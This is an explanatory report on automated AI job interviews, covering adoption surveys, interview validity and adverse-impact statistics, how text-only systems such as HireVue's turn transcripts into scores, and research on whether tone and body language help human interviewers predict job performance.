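# Automated AI job interviews: can systems that read only the words assess candidates fairly?

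## What is an automated job interview, and how is any interview judged?

An automated job interview is one in which software asks the questions, scores the answers, or does both. Employers use it mostly for screening early in hiring, often before a recruiter has spoken to anyone. The candidate may get a text chat, a phone call from a synthetic voice, or a list of questions to answer on camera. These interviews have spread mainly because of the volume of applications. Candidates now write applications with AI and send them through job boards that make applying nearly effortless, and recruiters have turned to AI to cope, as The Vindicator's *Your next job interview could be with an AI bot* (2026) describes. Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) makes the same link.

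Many systems that score these interviews read only a transcript, so a hesitation, a warm tone or an averted gaze cannot affect the score. That could make the scores fairer if those cues mostly reflect accent, looks or nerves, or less fair if they carry real evidence about how someone would do the job. Industrial psychologists have spent decades working out how to judge interviews between people, and their standards apply to software too.

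### Asking the questions and scoring the answers

A human interviewer usually does both tasks in one sitting, but software can take over either one without the other.

An AI interviewer is software that asks the candidate questions by chat, by voice or through an avatar (an animated face), regardless of who or what scores the answers. In an asynchronous interview, the candidate records answers to preset questions without an interviewer, and a person or a program scores the recording later. A text-only system scores only the candidate's words, whether typed or transcribed from speech by software. A multimodal system scores words together with features of the voice, the face or both.

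| Format | What puts the questions | What a human scorer can use | What a machine scorer can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed chat | A chatbot | The chat log | The chat log |
| Asynchronous audio or video | Preset questions on a screen | The recording | A transcript alone, or the transcript with voice and face |
| Live voice agent | An AI interviewer, by phone or browser | The recording or a transcript | A transcript alone, or the transcript with the voice |
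| Avatar | An AI interviewer with an animated face | The recording or a transcript | A transcript alone, or the transcript with voice and face |
| Live interview with a person | A human interviewer | The conversation itself | A transcript or recording, if the employer makes one |

The format a candidate sees is therefore a poor guide to what is assessed. Someone may dress up and look into the camera for twenty minutes for a system that assesses only their words. A recruiter who reads transcripts to save time also judges only the words.

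Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, separated the two tasks in an experiment. They advertised three real technology jobs in the United States, received 3,296 applications and randomly assigned applicants to an asynchronous interview, a live online interview or no interview. The asynchronous interviews had four versions, which were audio or video and scored by either AI or people. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool then each scored the same 1,019 interviews, so any difference between the two sets of scores comes from the scorers. Avery and colleagues also cite two 2025 experiments with the opposite arrangement, one by Jabarian and Henkel and one by Aka and colleagues, in which an AI agent talked with applicants in real time and humans evaluated them later.

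An employer's choice of format depends a good deal on the job. In *The Rise of the AI Interviewers*, a July 2026 feature from SHRM, the US association for human-resources staff, the co-founder of the vendor Tenzo AI recommends a voice-only call for nurses, truck drivers and machinists, and sees more use for video in customer-facing work. Few employers have adopted avatars. When Tenzo tried them, its co-founder said, candidates were less satisfied and the cost was much higher.

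### How many employers use them

Estimates range from about a tenth to nearly all, mostly because they measure different things. Most come from companies that sell hiring or job-search products, and they rely on what respondents say about their own workplaces.

The closest thing to a direct count of employers comes from TestGorilla, a company that sells pre-employment tests. It surveyed 1,084 organisations in the US and UK, and 21% of the American ones used generative AI for at least their initial interviews, according to Mearian (2025) in *Employers are Using AI to Interview You*. In August 2025, Resume.org, a résumé-building site, surveyed 1,399 full-time US workers who knew their company's hiring practices. HR Tech Feed's *Survey* reports that 57% said their company used AI in hiring, 34% of those companies used it for interviews, and half of the companies using it for interviews let it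 conduct them. Together, these percentages imply that about 19% of companies used AI for interviews, which is close to TestGorilla's figure, and that only about 10% let it conduct them.

In the Resume.org survey, 66% of companies that used AI for interviews said it analysed candidates' language, and 59% said it assessed tone or body language. Words-only scoring is therefore far from universal, though an employee answering the survey may not know what a vendor's software does with a video. HR Dive, covering the same survey, reports that 71% kept human oversight.

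Candidates report much more exposure. Greenhouse, which makes hiring software, surveyed 2,950 active job seekers for *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (2026). The 63% was up 13 percentage points in six months. This conflicts less with the employer figures than it seems to. If one employer in ten uses an AI interviewer, a person who reaches the first interview at ten unrelated employers has about a 65% chance of meeting at least one. SHRM also finds the strongest adoption in frontline, campus and early-career hiring, where one campaign can bring in thousands of applicants.

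Larger figures usually measure something other than the use of AI interviewers. *Recruiters admit to using AI robots for job interviews* (The Independent, 2026) reports that 83% of 500 recruiters used AI to speed up hiring in any capacity. *AI gets promoted to interviewer status in hiring, report finds* (Tilo, 2026) reports that 67% of HR professionals would trust AI to interview alone, which is an attitude rather than evidence of use.

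### Reliability and predictive validity

Reliability is how consistently the same answer gets the same score, whether from the same scorer or a different one. Researchers usually express it as a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when one set doesn't help predict the other. Suppose a recruiter gives five candidates 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, and a colleague gives the same five 3, 1, 2, 5 and 4. They agree on which two candidates are best but on little else, and their scores correlate at 0.60. Campion (2025), in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, reports about the same correlation for trained human raters, citing a study of job applications.

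Two scorers' results can correlate perfectly even if one gives every candidate a point less than the other. This does no harm when the same scorer assesses all the candidates, but it is a serious problem when different scorers do. Software can also easily be reliable without judging the quality of an answer, since a program that just counted the letters in each answer would return the same score every time.

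Predictive validity should rule out the letter counter. It is the correlation between interview scores and a later outcome, most often a supervisor's rating of job performance. Campion gives 0.20 as the typical raw correlation for mental ability tests. Suppose an interview does slightly better, at 0.24, and an employer compares two random candidates and hires the one with the higher score. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the chance of hiring the better worker is ½ + arcsin(0.24)/π, or about 58%, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Even when one candidate outscores the other by two standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average), the chance rises only to about 64%.

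The same validity of 0.24 looks better to an employer. A company that hires the top tenth of a large pool by interview score gets people who perform, on average, about 0.4 standard deviations above the typical applicant. So a score can be well worth using across a thousand hires and still be wrong about many of the individuals it ranks. This is one reason employers and rejected candidates can reach different verdicts on the same figure.

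### Why employers moved to structured interviews

A structured interview uses the same questions and scoring rules for every candidate. Each question assesses a competency, a job-related ability or habit such as problem solving, and often asks for a past example ("tell me about a time when..."). In an unstructured interview, the interviewer chooses questions as the conversation develops and forms an overall impression.

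Avery and colleagues trace structured interviews to large firms and industrial psychology in the twentieth century. The case for them was partly legal, since fixed questions and rules make it easier to show that a procedure is job-related, and partly statistical. McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues (1994), in *The Validity of Employment Interviews*, pooled 245 correlations from 86,311 people and found that validity depended on how the interviewer ran the interview, including how structured it was. In 1998, a summary by Schmidt and Hunter put predictive validity at 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones, and these became the standard textbook figures.

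Earlier estimates of how well interviews predict job performance were too high, mainly because of how researchers corrected for range restriction. An employer can compare interview scores with job performance only for the people it employs. If it hired them on those scores, the low scorers are missing and the correlation shrinks, so researchers scale it back up. But most validity studies give a new interview or test to existing staff, whom the employer hired on some other basis, and the shrinkage is then usually small. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), showed that earlier reviews had applied the large correction to those studies too.

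The estimates in a 2014 meta-analysis by Huffcutt and colleagues depend heavily on how they are corrected. The average raw correlations with supervisors' ratings were 0.36 for structured interviews and 0.13 for unstructured ones. Supervisors' ratings are unreliable, which lowers any correlation with them, so Sackett and colleagues divided by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which they put at 0.60, and got 0.46 and 0.17. Huffcutt and colleagues had also corrected for range restriction, assuming that employers in the studies of existing staff had originally hired only the top 5% of applicants, and got 0.70 and 0.36. Sackett and colleagues left the range correction off those studies, which made up 74% of the total. They averaged the result with their reworking of the 1994 data and got 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. At those correlations, choosing the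 candidate with the higher interview score would pick the better of two about 64% of the time with structured interviews and 56% with unstructured ones.

These two figures stayed the same in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which used newer data to lower the estimate for cognitive ability tests from 0.31 to 0.23 and raise the one for assessment centres. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the 2022 ranking of selection methods misleading because it mixes values that have a range correction with values that don't. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, reply that most of these criticisms are unrelated to the principle being disputed. The dispute matters most for whether interviews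 are better than other kinds of test, but structured interviews come out ahead of unstructured ones under every set of corrections above.

Validity also varies widely around the average. Sackett and colleagues put the middle 80% of structured-interview validities between 0.18 and 0.66, so a structured interview near the bottom of that range does no better than the average unstructured one. Huffcutt and Murphy, in *Structured interviews*, point out that "structured" covers up to 18 design elements, and that a typical interview uses about six of them, not always the same six. They also suspect that fluent talkers gain an advantage that the job may not warrant, as when a lively candidate for a tax accountant's job outshines a more distant one who knows more about tax. Software can ask every candidate the same questions, but someone still has to write good ones. Johnny Campbell, who runs a training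 company for recruiters, told SHRM that AI scales up broken interviewing rather than fixing it.

The 0.42 figure is corrected for unreliable performance ratings, so a vendor's raw correlation is not directly comparable with it. The raw 0.24 from the earlier example would become about 0.31 after the same correction. The interviews behind the 0.42 also predate automated scoring, so a machine-scored interview needs its own evidence of validity, even if its questions are structured.

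### Group differences and the four-fifths rule

An interview can predict performance and still pass far fewer people from one group than from another. The group difference, d, is the gap between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. If one group averages 3.6 on a five-point scale, another averages 3.4, and the standard deviation is 0.8, then d is 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 0.25. The groups overlap heavily at that size. About 60% of the higher-scoring group score above the other group's average, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

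Sackett and colleagues list a d of 0.23 for the difference between Black and White candidates in the US on structured interviews, 0.32 on unstructured ones and 0.79 on cognitive ability tests, with White candidates scoring higher on average in each case. Structure in interviews goes with a smaller gap as well as better prediction, and both are arguments for using it.

Candidates, though, experience an interview as passing or failing. Adverse impact means a markedly lower selection rate for one group than for another, whatever the employer intended. The usual first check in the United States is the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that federal agencies issued in 1978. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take an interview, and 30 men and 21 women advance. The women's selection rate (21%) divided by the men's (30%) is 0.70. This is below four-fifths, or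 0.80, so the result counts as a warning of adverse impact (what an employer must then do is a legal question). If three more women had advanced, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80.

With so few candidates, the warning could be a false alarm. If men and women had the same chance of advancing, a gap of nine or more in either direction would still occur about one time in six. With ten times as many candidates and the same percentages, the gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

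The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. Assuming bell-shaped scores and the structured-interview d of 0.23, a pass mark that admits 70% of the higher-scoring group admits about 62% of the other. That gives a ratio of 0.88, which satisfies the rule. If the pass mark admits only 30% of the higher-scoring group, the ratio drops to 0.75, and at 10% it is 0.65. The questions, the scorer and the candidates' answers are the same in all three cases, so readers of an audit need the pass mark as well as the ratio. Employers are likely to set a high pass mark in high-volume screening, where AI interviewers are most common.

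## How does a text-only system turn a spoken answer into a score?

A text-only system records each spoken answer, converts the speech to text, turns the text into numbers, calculates a score from those numbers and averages the scores across questions. The commercial tool in the hiring experiment by Avery and colleagues is a useful example because its vendor uses the same algorithms to score millions of interviews. Avery and colleagues don't name the vendor, but their description of the tool matches, in places word for word, the *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025), in which the hiring-software company HireVue explains its scoring. Many of the details below come from HireVue's documents.

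### Recording and transcription

Applicants in the experiment answered five questions, with a minute to practise and up to two minutes to speak for each. One question was about a time when they had to change course during an assignment. The recording may not show an applicant's first attempt, since HireVue suggests that employers allow unlimited retries.

Speech recognition then produces a transcript. Any error in the transcript carries through to the score, and the software makes more errors with some groups of speakers than with others. If HireVue's system finds too little content, perhaps because the answer was very short or the microphone failed, it gives no score and flags the answer for a person to review.

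Suppose a web designer gives this 60-word answer to the question about changing course. Italics mark stressed words, and brackets describe what a listener or viewer would notice.

> So, um (two-second pause), two days before launch the client dropped our biggest feature. I was *thrilled*, obviously (flat voice, then a short laugh). I called them Monday, no, Tuesday, and asked what they needed, which was, uh, one simple form. *I* never said we'd miss the date. I rewrote the schedule overnight (speeding up), we cut the rest, and we launched on time. I think they were happier, actually (smiles).

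A word-for-word transcript keeps all 60 words and loses everything in italics or brackets. Some systems also tidy the text. Allbert, Yazdani and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Speech-to-Text × LLM × Text-to-Speech Combinations for AI Interview Systems*, removed filler words and normalised the grammar before they analysed their interviews. After similar treatment, the designer's answer might read:

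> Two days before launch, the client dropped our biggest feature. I was thrilled, obviously. I called them Tuesday and asked what they needed, which was one simple form. I never said we'd miss the date. I rewrote the schedule overnight, we cut the rest, and we launched on time. I think they were happier, actually.

| In the recording | Word-for-word transcript | Tidied transcript |
|---|---|---|
| The pause, the change of pace and the smile | Lost | Lost |
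| Stress on "I" in "I never said" | Lost | Lost |
| Sarcasm in "thrilled" | Only the context suggests it | Only the context suggests it |
| "Monday, no, Tuesday" | Kept | Only "Tuesday" remains |
| "Um" and "uh" | Kept, if the software transcribes them | Lost |
| "I think" | Kept | Kept |
| Length | 60 words | 55 words |

When spoken, "*I* never said we'd miss the date" implies that somebody else did, but without the stress it could equally mean that the designer had doubts and kept quiet about them. The sarcasm is easier to recover from the words, because few people would be thrilled to lose a feature two days before launch. The transcript leaves out the pause entirely, whether it came from nerves, careful thought or a bad connection.

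Some of the speaker's manner still shows in the words. "Um" shows hesitation, and "I think" makes the last sentence less confident. Pace affects how much a candidate can say. Someone who speaks 150 words a minute can fit 300 words into a two-minute answer, compared with 220 for someone who speaks 110 a minute. The faster speaker has room for another example, even though the scorer doesn't measure speed.

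A typed chat interview loses no tone of voice because the candidate never speaks. The designer could delete "Monday" before sending the answer and add an emoji to make the joke obvious. Typing and writing skill matter more, which may or may not suit the job. Evidence about missing tone applies to transcribed speech and shouldn't count against chat interviews.

### From words to a score

The tool in the experiment turns each transcript into two sets of numbers. The simpler set is a "binary bag of words", which has a 1 for each listed word that appears in the answer and a 0 for each one that doesn't. Word order and repetition make no difference. If "schedule" is on the list, the designer gets a 1 for it, and would still get a 1 for saying it five times.

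The other set comes from RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook trained to fill in missing words in a large body of text. RoBERTa represents each word with numbers that depend on its context. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, gives the example of "green", which gets similar numbers in sentences about a green car and green grass but different ones in a sentence about a green initiative. Four of the five authors work at HireVue, which trained RoBERTa further on interview transcripts. For each answer, the model produces 768 numbers, none of which has a simple label such as "clarity" or "initiative".

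A second model turns all these numbers into a score. It is a regression, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = a + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

The x's describe the answer, the w's are the weights and a is a constant. Training finds weights that bring the scores close to the ratings people gave earlier answers. Liff and colleagues had only about 2,400 rated answers for each competency and well over 768 numbers describing each answer, so an ordinary regression would pick up coincidences. For example, if two strong candidates happened to mention canoeing, the word "canoe" could raise a candidate's score.

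Ridge regression, the type used in this tool, discourages that by penalising large weights. Liff and colleagues also penalise differences between the average scores of demographic groups. Their training therefore looks for the weights that make this total as small as possible:

prediction error + λ × (size of the weights) + β × (differences between groups)

A larger β makes the group differences smaller but also makes the scores agree less with the human ratings. How much agreement to give up is a matter of judgment, so two industrial psychologists compared the results for different values of β and chose one that left only small group differences while reducing agreement only slightly.

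Each competency has its own weights. In the experiment, every answer received one score from 0 to 5 for communication and another for the competency the question targeted, such as adaptability or composure. Avery and colleagues report that the tool averages "the scores for each competency across all questions", so it is unclear how much communication counts. In a call-centre study, Liff and colleagues first averaged the communication scores across questions, then gave that average the same weight as each other competency.

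How the tool combines the scores can change the result considerably. Suppose a candidate gets 4 for communication on all five questions and 2 for each of the five other competencies. If communication counts as one competency out of six, the final score is (4 + 5 × 2) ÷ 6, or about 2.3. If the tool averages all ten scores equally, the final score is 3.0. HireVue also lets employers give some competencies more weight than others.

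HireVue recommends that employers hide the numeric score from recruiters and show a tier instead, such as top, middle or bottom. Two candidates with nearly identical scores can then look quite different if a tier boundary falls between them.

To find out what affects a score, HireVue removes sentences and phrases from answers and measures how the score changes. "Handle change very easily" and "deal with challenges" were important phrases for adaptability. Anyone can describe themselves that way, whether or not it's true. The designer's answer describes someone adapting to a change but contains neither phrase. RoBERTa takes context into account, which should help with such answers, but a candidate can't check whether it did.

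### The human ratings behind the model

According to Avery and colleagues, the vendor trained its scoring model on over 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts. That figure probably counts ratings rather than interviews, because HireVue (2022) described its training data as more than 125,000 ratings of more than 30,000 answers. This fits the rating procedure, in which two or three people each rate an answer for communication and one other competency, producing four to six ratings per answer.

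The "expert" raters in the study by Liff and colleagues were 30 people with limited experience of rating interviews, whom the company hired and trained. They had up to two hours of general training, then a session of an hour or more for each competency. In those sessions they practised with a five-level scale from "novice" to "expert", which describes typical behaviour at the low, middle and high levels. At least one man and one woman rated each answer, and the model learned from the average rating.

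These raters were told to judge only the content of the answer, but they watched the videos, so they could hear the candidate's voice and see the candidate's face. The model then learned to reproduce their ratings from the words alone.

Candidates' voices could still affect the scores indirectly. Suppose raters unknowingly add half a point when a candidate sounds warm. If warm voices are equally common whatever words people use, this raises everyone's predicted score by about the same amount. But if 60% of the people who say "we" sound warm, compared with 40% of those who don't, answers containing "we" would get ratings about 0.1 points higher on average (0.5 × 0.2), and the model could learn to reward the word. It would then reward a candidate who says "we" in a flat voice, but not a warm speaker who says "I" instead. Giving the scoring model only the words prevents it from reacting to a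 particular candidate's tone, but doesn't remove the effect of tone on the ratings used to train it.

HireVue filtered out answers with sound problems or too few words from its training data, and it rescored or removed answers on which raters disagreed strongly. This makes the ratings more reliable, but it may also leave the model with fewer examples of unusual answers, because people are most likely to disagree about those.

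HireVue reports an average correlation of 0.69 between its models' scores and expert ratings. This measures how well the software imitates the raters, which is what the company trained it to do. If the raters overvalued polished storytelling, software that imitated them perfectly would too. Testing the raters and the software together requires comparing the scores with later job performance.

HireVue also scored faces until March 2020, when it stopped after internal research found that visual analysis no longer added much as language analysis improved, according to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*. Liff and colleagues give further reasons for using only text. Earlier research found larger group differences in models that included nonverbal behaviour, and some models that use facial images work less well for people with darker skin. Applicants may also dislike having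 software judge their expressions.

### Scoring with a rubric in a prompt

In a newer method, the developer gives a general-purpose large language model the transcript and a rubric, which describes what each score means, and asks for a rating. This method needs no regression or large set of rated answers. Talkpush, a recruitment-software company, sells a system of this kind. Its language model scores the full transcript from 0 to 5 against a separate rubric for each skill, with a short written explanation for each score. The system then combines the scores.

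The prompt can be very short. One from *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) gives the model a question, an answer and a competency, and tells it to rate the answer from 1 to 5 for "clarity, relevance, and depth". A 5 requires a perfect answer in which every point is relevant, and a 1 means the candidate fails to show the competency "regardless of guidance provided". The researchers used this prompt to score pairs of answers, one confident and one hedged. The rubric doesn't mention confidence, so the model has to determine whether "I think they were happier" is less clear than "They were happier".

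Human ratings can still be used as examples in the prompt. In *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring*, Huynh and Guerin (2026) describe a system that scores transcripts of the short, separate interviews many medical schools use for admissions. It cleans up the transcript, then scores each criterion separately using three examples. They measured agreement with human scores on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones. The prompted model reached 0.62, compared with 0.32 for models specially trained on the task. This is strong evidence that prompting can work with very few examples, though success is again measured by agreement with people.

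Prompting makes the scoring rules much easier to change. Making a regression reward different behaviour requires collecting new ratings and retraining it, while an employer using a prompt can edit a sentence. Two groups of applicants for the same job could therefore face different rules without anyone having tested the new ones. The underlying model can also change. In a guide for employers, HireVue lists changes in the availability of outside companies' models among its reasons for updating its products.

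A five-point rubric may also give less detail than five points suggest. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) collected 4,600 ratings that nine recent models gave to answers to behavioural questions. The ratings bunched together so much that the five-point scale worked like one with about two categories. An employer can't pick out the best tenth of its applicants from two categories, and averaging across several questions only partly solves the problem.

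The names of criteria can mislead too. *Towards Smarter Hiring* (2025) compared ratings by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo with those of HR managers on transcripts of spoken interviews. The models agreed strongly with the managers on "tone/politeness" and at best moderately on everything else, including fluency. But a model given only a transcript can judge tone only from the wording, so it can recognise "thank you" as polite without any information about whether the candidate sounded sincere.

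### Live voice agents and direct audio

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes the usual three-part design of a live voice agent. Speech recognition converts the candidate's words to text, a large language model writes a reply, and speech synthesis reads it aloud, setting suitable stress, intonation and pace for the agent's voice. Speech recognition usually discards the candidate's stress and intonation, although candidates might reasonably assume that the agent responds to how they sound.

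Zara, an interviewer from the company micro1, works this way in conversations of 20 to 30 minutes. Allbert and colleagues, several of whom work at micro1, report that its language model receives the latest answer, the earlier conversation, the skills in the job description and any questions the employer has added, then writes the next question. If the designer said "*I* never said we'd miss the date", a human interviewer might ask who did. The language model in an agent like Zara would receive the words without the stress, so it would have much less basis for asking.

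The loss of vocal cues affects the system's questions even when people do the scoring. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment with applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines, human recruiters could review both the recording and the transcript before deciding. They could hear the stress on a word such as "I", but only after the interview, when it was too late to ask a follow-up question. *Beyond the Resumé* (Stuart, Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) combines questioning and scoring more closely, using a language-model interviewer that updates its estimates of the applicant's level on a rubric during the conversation. In tests on simulated applicants with preset ability levels, the estimates moved towards those levels.

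Some 2026 products do use the audio. HireVue launched a voice-based AI Interviewer on June 18 (HireVue, 2026). ElevenLabs software transcribes the conversation, and OpenAI models write the questions and summarise the interview. According to HireVue's guide, a third company, Speechace, receives both the audio and the transcript and rates the candidate's English, including fluency and pronunciation. HireVue's older AI-scored interviews still use only text, so a candidate can't tell from the vendor's name whether pronunciation counts.

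*PolyInterview* (2026) describes a practice platform for job seekers that assesses speech and video as well as words. Two language-model evaluators assess the content and wording of each answer, while a speech evaluator assesses pronunciation, fluency and prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech). A fourth evaluator analyses eye contact, facial expression, posture and gesture in the video. Because each channel is evaluated separately, the developer can tell which channel lowered a score.

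It is harder to tell whether a system relies only on the words when a single model takes in speech directly. The model receives pauses and intonation but may make little use of them. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) traced this information through several audio-language models. All of them captured it strongly in the first stage of processing, but many failed to use it in their answers.

*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) tested the same problem by erasing acoustic information inside two models and measuring the drop in performance. On natural dialogue, the drop was 3.1% for Ultravox and 18.0% for Qwen2-Audio. Ultravox was therefore working much as if it had only a transcript, while Qwen2-Audio relied more on sound. To find out whether tone affects its scores, an employer would have to run a similar test, for instance by having an actor record the same words in several ways.

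## What do tone, cadence and body language tell a human interviewer?

A recruiter who only reads the web designer's answer misses the stress, the flat voice and the smile. How much that matters depends on whether such cues change an interviewer's rating and, separately, whether they help predict how well the candidate would do the job.

Vocal cues come from how someone speaks, including pitch, loudness, pace, pauses and intonation. Nonverbal cues are those an observer can see, such as facial expression, gaze, posture, gesture and appearance.

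*Nonverbal Cues in the Employment Interview*, a 1985 study by Gifford and colleagues, used a "lens model" adapted from the psychologist Egon Brunswik to separate what a cue reveals about an applicant from how interviewers interpret it. Interviewers can't observe a quality such as motivation directly, so they infer it from cues. The model compares each cue's correlation with the quality itself to its correlation with the interviewer's judgment. A cue misleads if it correlates strongly with the judgment but not at all with the quality. The quality is hard to measure. Gifford and colleagues had to use applicants' assessments of themselves, and most later studies use supervisors' ratings, which are also imperfect.

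### How far the cues move ratings

*Speaking without words* (Martín-Raugh, Kell and colleagues, 2023) provides the broadest evidence on the first question, combining 63 studies with 4,868 participants. Professional appearance correlated with interview ratings at 0.62, eye contact at 0.45 and head movement at 0.43. Eye contact is about as closely related to interview ratings as structured interview scores are to job performance (0.42 in the revised estimates by Sackett and colleagues).

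Martín-Raugh and colleagues found that the interview's structure, medium and length made little difference to these correlations. Smiling evidently affects ratings even when the questions and scoring rules are fixed. Dress and facial expression had stronger effects on ratings in studies with more female candidates, so a blank expression may lower a woman's rating more than a man's.

The correlations may overstate what happens in real hiring. The effects were larger in laboratory experiments than in field studies. Martín-Raugh, writing for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, suggests that people playing applicants have little reason to answer well, which leaves more room for appearance and manner to affect ratings. Experiments also tend to exaggerate the cue under study. An actor may give the same answer calmly and anxiously, so that the two versions differ only in manner, whereas real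 candidates also differ in what they say. PsyPost's *Psychology experiment shows anxious nonverbal behavior harms job interview ratings* (2023) describes an experiment of this sort, in which the anxious version scored about 3.5 out of 5 and the calm one just over 4.

*Nonverbal Behavior in Selection Interviews* (2024), by Tescari and Bangerter, found a less consistent pattern in short extracts from 70 mock structured interviews. Candidates with attractive voices received higher ratings, and those who seemed anxious received lower ones. Neither overall physical appearance nor small individual cues correlated with ratings.

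A newer meta-analysis of 204 samples from 145 studies seems to go further. It found that communication style and looks each influenced first impressions at work more than the substance of what people said or wrote, according to the University of Florida's *First impressions at work drive hiring, promotions* (2026). First impressions often form in under a minute, before a candidate has said much of substance, so this ranking doesn't mean that interviewers ignore the answers over the following half hour. The meta-analysis also found that people form one broadly good or bad impression instead of judging competence, warmth and trustworthiness separately. This may be more relevant to interviews, because a rating for "problem solving" could then depend a good deal on how much the candidate smiled.

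### Reading, hearing and watching the same pitch

In *The sound of intellect*, Schroeder and Epley (2015) kept the words constant and changed only how people received them. Eighteen MBA students each recorded a roughly two-minute pitch to the employer they most wanted to work for. Then 162 visitors to a Chicago museum each took the role of the employer for one pitch, which they watched on video, heard as audio or read as a transcript.

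| Average rating | Watched | Heard | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellect (−5 to 5) | 1.09 | 0.91 | −0.70 |
| General impression (0 to 10) | 5.98 | 5.69 | 4.78 |
| Likelihood of hiring (0 to 10) | 4.46 | 4.34 | 3.06 |

Hearing the candidate made a clear difference, and seeing the candidate as well made almost none.

One possible explanation is that speech looks clumsy on paper. To test this, Schroeder and Epley had the same students write their pitches as letters, which some of a second group of visitors read. The letters did no better than the transcripts, with average intellect ratings of 0.31 for letters, 0.35 for transcripts and 1.12 for audio. The students had predicted that a written pitch would be received about as well as a spoken one.

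Four stage actors then read the letters aloud, and in a further experiment 18 untrained museum visitors did. Ratings of the candidates' intellect rose again, although the voices belonged to other people. With the museum visitors' readings, the likelihood of hiring was 7.85 out of 10 when people heard the letters and 6.74 when they read them. Professional recruiters also favoured the pitches they heard. These recruiters came from Fortune 500 companies, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Sound of Intellect*.

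Schroeder and Epley's explanation is that intonation and pace let a listener hear someone thinking. In their earlier experiments, varied pitch did the most to make a speaker seem thoughtful, and actors who read a speech with "little feeling or life" seemed less thoughtful. But an actor who reads a candidate's letter aloud knows only what is in the letter about the candidate, so at least part of the benefit comes from having a voice at all.

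An employer that listens to some candidates and reads the transcripts of others would therefore rate the second group more than a point lower on a ten-point scale, whereas reading everyone's transcript needn't change how the candidates rank. Schroeder and Epley compared average ratings and didn't measure how good the candidates actually were, so their results don't show whether listening helps an employer choose the better person.

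### Do the cues predict performance?

In *Aural and visual sources of validity in structured employment interviews*, Motowidlo and Burnett (1995) recorded simulated interviews with 40 managers from three utility companies and collected performance ratings from the managers' supervisors. They then asked 194 students to rate the managers from the recordings. The students' ratings correlated with the supervisors' at 0.36 among students who saw and heard the interviews, 0.33 among those who only heard them and 0.32 among those who watched with the sound off.

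So students who hadn't heard a word predicted the supervisors' ratings about as well as students who had heard everything. The sound-only and sight-only ratings correlated at 0.53, so the information in them overlapped. The best weighted combination of the two would correlate with the supervisors' ratings at about 0.37, close to what the students with both sight and sound achieved.

With 40 managers, the 95% interval around 0.33 runs from about 0.02 to 0.58, which is too wide to rank the three conditions. Each figure pools the judgments of about six students per manager, and a single interviewer would probably do worse. The students who only listened heard both the words and the voice, so the comparison can't isolate what tone adds to a transcript.

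In *Why visual and vocal interview cues can affect interviewers' judgments*, DeGroot and Motowidlo (1999) measured the cues themselves. They combined pitch, pitch variability, speech rate, pauses and variation in loudness into one vocal score. This score correlated with supervisors' performance ratings at 0.18 among 60 utility managers and at 0.20 among 110 managers at a news-publishing company. A visual score combining attractiveness, smiling, gaze, hand movement and body orientation correlated with performance at 0.14 at the news-publishing company, just short of statistical significance.

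With a correlation of 0.20, an employer who compared two of these managers on voice alone would pick the better performer about 56% of the time. The margin of error is also wide here. For the 60 utility managers, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval for the correlation from slightly below zero to about 0.41.

DeGroot and Motowidlo also looked at why the correlations arise. Liking, trust and credibility accounted for the link between vocal cues and job performance, and for the links between both sets of cues and interviewers' judgments. Managers whom people like and trust may do a better job because their staff cooperate more, or supervisors may simply give higher ratings to people they like.

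The second possibility could explain the whole result. Suppose a pleasant voice correlates at 0.4 with being likeable, and likeability correlates at 0.5 with a supervisor's rating. If nothing else connects them, voice and rating will correlate at 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.20, even if likeable managers perform no better than anyone else. Motowidlo and Burnett themselves noted that interviewers and supervisors may make the same mistakes when they interpret the same cues. Measures that don't depend on anyone's impression, such as errors or resolved complaints, would be a much better test than supervisors' ratings.

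On a more generous view, these cues reflect personality. *Can nonverbal cues be used to make meaningful personality attributions*, by DeGroot and Gooty (2009), used videotaped interviews with 110 managers and found that raters could form judgments of personality from a single channel. If an energetic voice usually belongs to an energetic person, noticing it helps the interviewer. But raters will also form judgments from cues that have nothing to do with personality.

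*Studies of the structured behavioral interview* (1992), by Motowidlo and colleagues, found an average validity of 0.22 for recruiters' ratings across about 500 people. Three doctoral students then rated 146 of the recruiters' interviews from audiotapes and written summaries, and their ratings also predicted performance. *The validity of situational interview ratings*, a master's thesis by Thakur (1996), describes a further analysis from the same work. The recruiters' face-to-face ratings did not improve predictions based on the ratings of people who had only listened or read, but those people's ratings did improve predictions based on the recruiters' ratings. This is good evidence that an employer can do without the visual cues, but weaker evidence for doing without the voice, because some of the material was audio.

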